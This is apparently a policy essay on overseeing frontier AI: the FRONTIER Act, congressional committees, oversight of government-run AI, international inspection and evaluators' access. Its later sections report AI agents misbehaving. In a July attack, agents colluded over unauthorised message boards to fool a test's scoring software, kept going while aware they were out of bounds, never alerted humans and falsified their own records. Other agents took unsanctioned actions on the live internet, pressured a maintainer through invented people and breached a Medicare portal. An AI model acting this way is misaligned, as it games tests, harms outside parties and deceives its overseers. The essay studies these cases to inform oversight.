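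The licensing rules give IVOs a reason to put warnings in writing, even when this displeases a client. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the fault, recommended adequate corrections and been ignored. Civil liability adds little pressure, because a licensed IVO is immune from suits over a catastrophe unless clear and convincing evidence shows that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act thus protects the assessor from liability, whereas SB 813 would have protected the certified developer.

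The government may order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This allows for back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of an assessor's work to check the first report. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the industry. The report would go to two committees with the power to change the law, but neither they nor the office could discipline an individual IVO.

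### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

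A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring ten years in prison.

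The developer can ask for a hearing, in which the Secretary has to justify the order. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could lose a month and a half of business to a mistaken order before a court reviews it. That is a serious loss, but a court could hardly evaluate a new model's dangers within days, and the damage is limited because the order expires soon.

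The word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending", and any foreseeable risk that a model carries today is arguably present. A cautious Secretary could read the definition narrowly and never act, while an aggressive one could treat it as a general power over frontier models.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would be a clear improvement on June's export controls. An administration could still try to justify a similar restriction on other grounds.

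### The missing office

Apart from the emergency orders, almost everything in the scheme depends on an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the IVOs, receive incident reports and decide disputes over redactions. The July text creates the post in one line of its definitions, which adds only that the Secretary fills it.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects mainly to how little the bill does to set up the office that would implement it. The text has no section establishing the office, authorises no money for it, and gives it no special hiring authority and very limited power to charge fees. The June draft had given broadly the same work to the director of CAISI, along with $100 million a year and permission to pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The FRONTIER Act does not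 mention CAISI, which had recently lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" if the bill passes in roughly its current form.

The bill's timetable strengthens this objection. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing. A very large developer must then retain an IVO within a year after the office first licenses one that has room for a client, and its first report could come six months later. Even if the office met every deadline, it would receive its first report about two years after the bill became law. The duty to retain an IVO would never take effect if the office granted no licences, so an administration that disliked the scheme could stop its most important part by leaving the office short of staff.

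Part of the explanation is probably procedural. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors divided it by subject. CAISI's legal basis went to the Science Committee, and the safety rules went mainly to Energy and Commerce. According to Saxena, Obernolte has said the pieces could be recombined into one bill. Recombining them might restore the money for CAISI, but it wouldn't by itself fund a different office that has taken over CAISI's intended work.

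The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the new post as having "narrow" powers to make rules. That description is hard to reconcile with the task of deciding whether a private firm's entire testing plan is adequate to keep frontier models acceptably safe. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an Under Secretary without expert staff would have formal authority over the IVOs, but the IVOs would have the real authority. The sponsors gave a better answer in November, when Trahan proposed that the Senate confirm the head of the scheme.

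### The November revisions

Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Besides requiring Senate confirmation, the bill would guarantee access for evaluators, have the government assign them to developers, and allow corrective orders.

Assignment may be the most important of these changes. Under the July text, the developer hires its own IVO, and the bill itself doesn't stop it from replacing a strict one with a more agreeable one, although later regulations might. If the government assigns the IVO, the IVO no longer has to win the developer's business. Corrective orders would give the regulator an option between a recommendation the developer can decline and an emergency order that shuts a model down. With only those two options, a regulator will often do nothing, because most faults are too serious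 to ignore but don't justify a shutdown.

Senate confirmation would bring the post into line with the other under secretaries of Commerce, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Senators could question a nominee about her competence and her ties to the industry. But confirmation wouldn't fund her staff, and a slow one could delay the rules, so the missing budget and hiring authority are still the first things to look for in the new text.

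The revisions also change the bill's effect on the states. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said this was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could have lost working rules long before the federal office was ready to replace them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the November version instead sets a federal minimum and lets more protective state laws stand. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law designed differently from the federal one protects people more.

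This removes much of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

Critics of the earlier versions had focused on the same clause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state law made it harmful on balance. The July bill narrowed the override. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised that change and the auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

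The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill did not. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, observes that an employee could lose their job for using the bill's confidential channel for incident reports, which is open to any member of the public. An IVO's right of access to staff is less useful if the staff are afraid to talk.

The bill has moved slowly. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models after the July attack. Obernolte then spoke of a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 29 November Broadband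 Breakfast reported that the revised text was still not public.

If this bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate. That improves the prospects of Trahan's version, but Trump can veto it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is support in both parties for mandatory frameworks, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

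### Other federal designs

Several competing proposals would give more of the work to the government. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, wants mandatory government review of frontier models. Developers could no longer decline to take part, as they can under the June executive order. His proposal would also put public employees in charge of the examinations, so the agency would need many more testers than under the FRONTIER Act.

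Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes government examiners whom a developer could not send away, as it can with METR. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group considers the Act better than the June draft but objects that it overrides state law and provides no channel for whistleblowers.

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a stronger CAISI. Building on an existing office would save the months needed to find a new head and recruit a team, an advantage the FRONTIER Act gave up. But CAISI's experience is in testing by agreement with companies, and companies have reason to prefer a regulator that began as a partner. The plan would strengthen oversight only if CAISI gained the power to demand access and stop a release, rather than just more money and staff.

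Unlike the industry-funded standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, all of these would get their authority from public law from the start.

### Private verifiers or public examiners

Supporters of private verifiers usually argue that they are quick to set up and can attract scarce talent. METR had a team inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and no agency could have hired one that fast. The speed advantage shrinks once a verdict has legal force, because someone must first write the rules and license the firms. Under the FRONTIER Act's schedule, that takes roughly as long as starting a modest inspectorate.

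The talent argument is stronger, since many private-sector testers would not accept government pay. But they learned much of what they know by working with developers. A strict rule on independence from the AI industry could exclude the most competent applicants, while a lax one would allow licenses for firms that depend on the companies they judge. The bill leaves this choice to regulations. A sensible rule might allow past work for developers but forbid any other business with them during an assessment and for some time afterwards.

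An agency has the great advantage of having no client, but it does have political superiors. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department exists to promote American business, appoints the Under Secretary and alone decides on emergency orders. A president who wanted a particular model released could pressure that one official. Private verifiers offer some protection because their findings would exist in writing outside the government. State attorneys general don't work for the president, and some belong to the other party. They could opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block or suspend theirs.

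The bill also provides less public accountability than the word "agency" suggests. Reports that IVOs give the government are exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would see redacted versions on the developer's website, and Congress would get an annual summary of incidents with the names removed. It is reasonable to withhold details that would help an attacker, but the public would have trouble telling whether the regulator was doing its job carefully.

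On balance, private organisations are better placed to do the testing, at least for the next few years, but a public body should choose the tester, receive the full findings and make the decision. Trahan's November revisions come closer to this than the July text, and experiments with auditors in other industries give some support to having a third party assign them. The government would still need a public office with some testers of its own. Without them, it could not tell whether an IVO applying for a licence was good or only seemed so, or know which findings to have checked again. Licensing private verifiers can reduce the number of experts a government has to employ, but the few it does employ would have to be skilled enough to find flaws in METR's work.

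## Legislatures and watchdogs, and AI that governments run themselves

An agency can question a company, but it can do little about the president or minister above it. A legislature can question both the company and that official, and it can also rewrite the agency's powers and set its budget. This matters most when a government builds or runs an AI system itself, because the regulator and the operator then work for the same person.

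### Powers that an agency lacks

Committees of Congress can subpoena officials as well as companies, legally ordering them to testify or hand over documents, and can publish much of what they learn. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records from the Commerce Department. According to Lau and colleagues, the records showed that the department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers by May. A regulator inside that department, where the FRONTIER Act would put one, could hardly have published the records against the secretary's wishes.

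In practice, the majority party controls subpoenas. After the July attack on Hugging Face, House Democrats were in the minority and could only send OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, could get the chief executives under oath. The power passes to the Democrats on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations Democrats have promised, including one into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Trump can veto their bills but not their hearings (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

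A subpoena to the executive branch can take years to work. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021 after litigation. A committee asking about a particular AI model might not get its answer until after the government had replaced the model.

Congress also controls spending. It can refuse to fund a system, or fund an office of testers that the president did not request, though the second is harder to enforce. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to chair the House Science Committee, accuses agencies of withholding money that Congress told them to spend, and wants laws that are "more prescriptive" about its use, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. Funding an AI inspectorate would therefore not guarantee that it hired staff.

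### Divided jurisdiction, turnover and time

No congressional committee is responsible for AI. A Senate subcommittee on disaster management, led by Republican Josh Hawley, is investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, scheduled a hearing with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

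Some overlap between committees' jurisdictions is healthy, since a finding that one chair ignores may interest another. But overlap also lets party leaders choose who hears a witness. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of a briefing with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in late November. Nvidia's board was then investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him, so that committee was probably the best equipped to judge what he said.

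Turnover is a second weakness. Every House seat is up for election every two years. When a chamber changes hands, as both will in January, every committee in it gets a new chair and many get new staff. Some members stay long enough to learn a subject well (Lofgren has been in the House for 31 years), but they specialize in a few fields at most.

Members also have little time. In September, ten representatives from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and it left a day early because Speaker Johnson cancelled Thursday's votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House would have held no hearing during the recess on a model released in that period.

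### Proposals for a dedicated committee

Several Democrats want to address these weaknesses by creating a committee solely for AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked that the next Congress start with a bipartisan select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* connects the request with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of a rush to build AI that can improve itself.

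Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request two weeks later. The committee he proposed would hold hearings, bring in technical experts, coordinate work across the Senate and recommend policy. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn about AI but could not maintain expertise and oversight as a permanent institution can. MeriTalk adds that his letter did not specify the committee's membership or jurisdiction. Those details would determine whether it had any power.

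Recent history gives Luján some support. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, formed a Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, arguing that AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. The group heard from many experts and in 2024 recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but no major law on AI safety followed. The House now has an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus is a voluntary association of members, so it cannot subpoena the company involved.

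The contest for Senate majority leader brought the idea more attention in November. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement and wrote to both candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with the technology. He also wrote that the committee would help position the Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. Such an appeal is ordinary in a letter to party leaders, but partisan advantage is a poor basis for a committee that will need Republican votes and, after some future election, a Republican chair.

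Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen's plan would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science, and give existing committees more power to oversee the AI sector. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, wants a joint select committee and is mainly concerned about the automation of AI research itself. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats that threat as urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

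A joint committee would spare witnesses and staff from repeating their work, and it could give both chambers the same account of an incident. But it is harder to set up because the House must also agree to it, whereas the Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution. Neither requires the president's signature.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics", including the topics covered. Both remarks appear in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Chairs have an interest in keeping their jurisdiction, but Cruz's objection is reasonable against a committee with exclusive control of AI, because that committee would have to learn banking, medicine and defence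 from the beginning. The objection is much weaker against Luján's version, which would "complement, not displace" the others. But if the existing chairs keep all their powers under that version, they can ignore the new committee.

Senate Democrats have not announced a decision. They re-elected Schumer on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, and Lau and colleagues wrote that day that he had not said where he stood on an AI committee. Two days later he announced a leadership team that includes Luján as vice chair of outreach (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Stanton also lists Gallego among the senators who said they voted for Schumer, so Van Hollen's defeat was not a vote against a committee.

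House Democrats were reported in September to be preparing a select committee with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions.

### AI that a government runs in secret

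So far the party being overseen has been a company. Governments also use AI for intelligence and war, and a government could take over the development of the most capable models. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, explains why national security AI is harder to oversee. National security work is already a black box to the public because it is secret. Machine learning adds a second one, because even the people who operate a model often cannot trace how it reached its output.

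A security clearance lets legislators see classified information, but that may not be enough to oversee an agency's use of AI. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to choose whom to watch. A cleared legislator can ask for the list of names and the rules that officials followed, but if the officials cannot explain why the model picked a particular person, neither the legislator nor a judge can tell whether the reason was lawful. People outside the agency are also unlikely to raise an alarm, because those affected don't know that a model was involved.

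An executive agency cannot be the only overseer of an AI system that the government runs itself. The president can dismiss the agency's head and, through the classification rules, largely controls who else may learn what the agency found. Even a conscientious examiner would have to report a president's misuse of a model to people who answer to that president. Parliamentary systems have the same problem, since one minister may be responsible for both the security services and the office that tests their models.

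The congressional intelligence committees are the main outside check in the United States. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and to approve each covert action in writing. Congress could extend the written-approval rule to AI, for example by requiring a signed approval, with notice to the committees, before an agency lets a model take part in decisions to use force. Members would still depend on what agencies chose to tell them, and agencies have misled them before. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had to write to the administration for answers about how it judges the national security risk of commercial models. His office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) calls the administration's standards "opaque".

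Courts can order a government to stop, which no committee can do by itself. But a court can act only when someone brings a valid case, and in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it would affect them. The special court that approves intelligence surveillance sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

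Inspectors general have better access to information because they work inside federal agencies and can demand the agencies' records. They report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Defense Department's inspector general could find out whether a unit tested a model before using it and whether anyone overruled the testers. The Secretary of Defense can stop such an investigation on national security grounds, but has to give Congress the reasons.

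Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Defense Department's, without that notice. The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, and in September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the dismissals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

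The statute provided for a delay and an explanation, but in this case there was neither. Inspectors general can still be useful, since most of their staff kept working. But anyone who proposes an inspector general as the chief safeguard on a secret AI programme should assume that the president can remove that inspector general.

Boards created by statute have the same weakness. Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes, with five members and a limit on how many could come from one party. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member, too few for the board to open new investigations.

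### A board for a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a stronger kind of board. The paper considers what should happen if the US government took control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, but takes no position on whether it should. One advantage of such a project is that it could set a single standard for stopping without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. A serious disadvantage is that no independent operator would be left to object.

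Her board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal power to approve or refuse the project's main decisions. Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that a system is safe for a given use, at four points:

1. before the main training run begins,
2. after it, but before further training for particular skills and safety,
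3. before anyone uses the model inside the project,
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each point the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. This gives the board the strong position Aghion and Tirole described, where nothing happens without the overseer's signature. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers may be able to train very advanced models before convincing safety cases for those models are possible, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

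A board's voting rule can make a large difference to how often it approves dangerous models. If each member of a nine-person board has a 30% chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous model, and the members err independently, a simple majority of five approves it about 10% of the time. Requiring six votes cuts this to about 2.5%, but it also delays more safe models. If each member has an 80% chance of approving a safe model, the stricter rule holds it up about 9% of the time instead of 2%. Both calculations make the board look more reliable than it would be, because nine people who read the same safety case will tend to make the same mistake.

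The board therefore needs more than one source of information. In this design, reports of dangerous capabilities go to the board, named officials, an internal audit team and a separate group that estimates risk. Any technical employee could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but the need for senior approval limits the harm to a short interruption.

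Employees who disagree with a technical decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command. She borrows this process from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and adds a representative who speaks for the employee, so that the employee can stay anonymous. Existing law might not protect an employee who is identified, since it covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", and the danger from an untested model is often neither specific nor easy to prove.

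Congress is not on the list of those who receive reports of dangerous capabilities. It would create the board and then rely on it, which seems unwise after what happened to the privacy board in 2025. The intelligence committees, or a new AI committee, should receive the same reports from the start, in case a president empties the board.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has overseen a secret, dangerous, government-run technology once before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons production under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a joint committee to oversee it. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five from the same party.

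The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later used for intelligence. Unlike other joint committees, this one could also write bills and report them to both chambers. It had nearly exclusive jurisdiction over atomic energy, so few other members of Congress could contradict it. By the 1960s the Commission needed the committee's authorisation for its entire budget.

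It also solved the problem of expertise, with a small permanent staff who held security clearances and members who stayed for years. A commissioner who gave an evasive answer might well face a member who remembered the previous evasion. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, served on it from its creation until he retired at the end of 1974.

But the committee wanted the programme to succeed, and often to move faster. Its chairman in 1949, Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, which the Commission's own scientific advisers opposed. In the 1950s it pressed for more reactors than the Eisenhower administration wanted. It also pushed through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability for nuclear accidents. James Ramey had been a lawyer at the Commission before he directed the committee's staff from 1956 to 1962, and he then became a commissioner.

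This doesn't fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture very well, because much of the enthusiasm was the members' own and began before there was much of a nuclear industry. But the effect was similar for a citizen worried about reactor safety, because the only legislators with full information were also the technology's strongest supporters.

By the early 1970s critics were objecting that the same institutions promoted reactors and judged their safety. Congress split up the Commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a new agency. In January 1977 the House stripped the joint committee of its power over legislation, and Congress abolished it later that year and divided its work among several committees. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a joint intelligence committee modeled on the abolished one. Congress adopted neither that proposal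 nor the commission's alternative, a single intelligence committee in each chamber with power over both legislation and funding.

An AI committee should have the intelligence committees' right to information and cleared expert staff, but not their monopoly. Other standing committees should keep their power to investigate and legislate, and to see the same documents when the subject falls within their remit. Limiting how long members may serve is a less certain remedy. The Senate Intelligence Committee had an eight-year limit, partly to stop members getting too close to the agencies, but the Senate dropped it in 2004 because members were leaving just as they had learned the subject.

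### International inspection

All these institutions belong to the state whose AI they would examine, whereas an international inspectorate would not. It could also tell other governments whether that state was keeping its promises. Luján and Van Hollen urged Trump in September to negotiate with China on standards for developing and testing frontier models, according to Keith. Each country would want a way to check that the other was following those standards.

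The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors visit to count it, take samples and maintain cameras and seals. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. For decades inspectors mainly checked what a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. Countries can now choose to sign an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

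These rights depend on the consent of the inspected state. Governments can refuse individual inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian facilities they volunteer. Those two countries also lead in AI, so the IAEA's record shows little about whether they would open their secret programmes. New START, between the United States and Russia, is a better precedent. Until it expired in February 2026, the agreement let each country inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, though no inspections had taken place since 2020.

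The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has no comparable rights. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, assess existing research and write an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They cannot enter a laboratory or demand a test result, and their mandate excludes military uses. The panel can give governments that lack their own testing office a reliable account of the risks. It could also help negotiators agree on which capabilities are dangerous, but it cannot find out whether a particular government has built a system that has them.

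An AI inspectorate would also have to decide what to count. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone with access to a model can copy it in hours. The chips used to train the model are easier to locate, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project develop ways to verify agreements through controls built into the chips. Inspectors could then check how much computing a site had used, and perhaps whether a declared training run had stayed within its limits. To learn what the resulting model could do, they would have to test it, which would give foreign inspectors access to one of a government's most valuable secrets.

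## What overseers must be able to see and order

Closer access lets an oversight body establish more about a model, but it also gives the body more secrets to protect and often makes it more dependent on the developer that grants access. Every oversight body faces this trade-off, and foreign inspectors inside a government's AI laboratory would face an extreme form of it.

### Seven levels of access

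The table ranks the levels roughly by how much a developer gives up in granting them. An evaluator with one level does not automatically have those above it in the table.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer promises and says it found | Whether either is true |
| Queries to the released model | How the public version behaves with its safeguards running | What the model could do without them |
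| Versions with safeguards off | Something nearer the model's full ability | How often it would misbehave in ordinary use |
| Internal, undeployed models | What the developer's own systems and staff are exposed to | What those models have already done |
| Training and deployment logs | What models did, and often the reasoning they wrote down | Anything the logs missed or a model altered |
| Staff interviews | How the developer made the logs, and who knew what | What the staff don't know or won't say |
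| Weights and code | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and how it responds to retraining | What the model would do when it believes nobody is testing it |

The two published accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face show how much a developer's own report can leave out. OpenAI reconstructed the events and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But its report includes essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words, according to the LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. METR's report quotes that reasoning at length, so readers can judge whether the agents knew they were out of bounds. In OpenAI's defence, the technology newsletter Platformer points out that no law required the company to publish as much as it did.

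Querying a model gives an evaluator direct evidence, but a test may find nothing dangerous only because it was too short. METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before its 2025 release and used only simple supporting software. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's view that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk. An access agreement should therefore specify time and computing power as well as the model.

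### Safeguards off: the British test runs

Released models come with filters that block dangerous requests, so testing them as an ordinary user measures the model and the filters together. Developers allow UK AISI to switch the filters off. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with the developers' cyber filters disabled and internet access enabled so that agents could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

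Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, about a fifth, compared with one of Sol's 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional test.

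The runs show that the behaviour is possible and that a model can keep it up for days. If the filters had been on, they might have stopped the agents early and given AISI a much more reassuring result.

### Logs and staff: the July attack

An internal prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the July attack, so no test of a public model would have caught it. Outsiders needed OpenAI's logs to find out what the prototype had done.

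Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, along with the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together.

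Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had alerted one.

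The investigators nearly had to publish on much weaker evidence. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity.

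It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search and partly overlapping with the first set. The investigators used these to trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent, and estimated coverage at a little over 90% of activity. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, so a report finished after the second visit would have left that out. Other overseers could use the same method wherever a developer keeps two separate records of the same events.

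The investigators produced a detailed account of one week, with little on the causes of what happened. They could not run the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the company said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same again, or something worse. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

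An oversight body should be able to order a developer to preserve a dangerous model and run it under supervision, even when the developer is right to lock it up. Otherwise the best evidence would be lost with the model.

The investigators also had to read the transcripts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied the other 5% or so of the agents. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. An overseer would do better with a model from another source. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run on the developer's premises without sending the developer's logs to a competitor, though it would probably be less capable.

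### An unreported breach: the Medicare portal

In the July case the victim had already disclosed the attack, so outsiders knew to ask about it. An earlier breach went unnoticed outside OpenAI for twelve weeks. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

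The delay in reporting the breach is more troubling than the damage it caused. Papers released in parliament in November show that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay but said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

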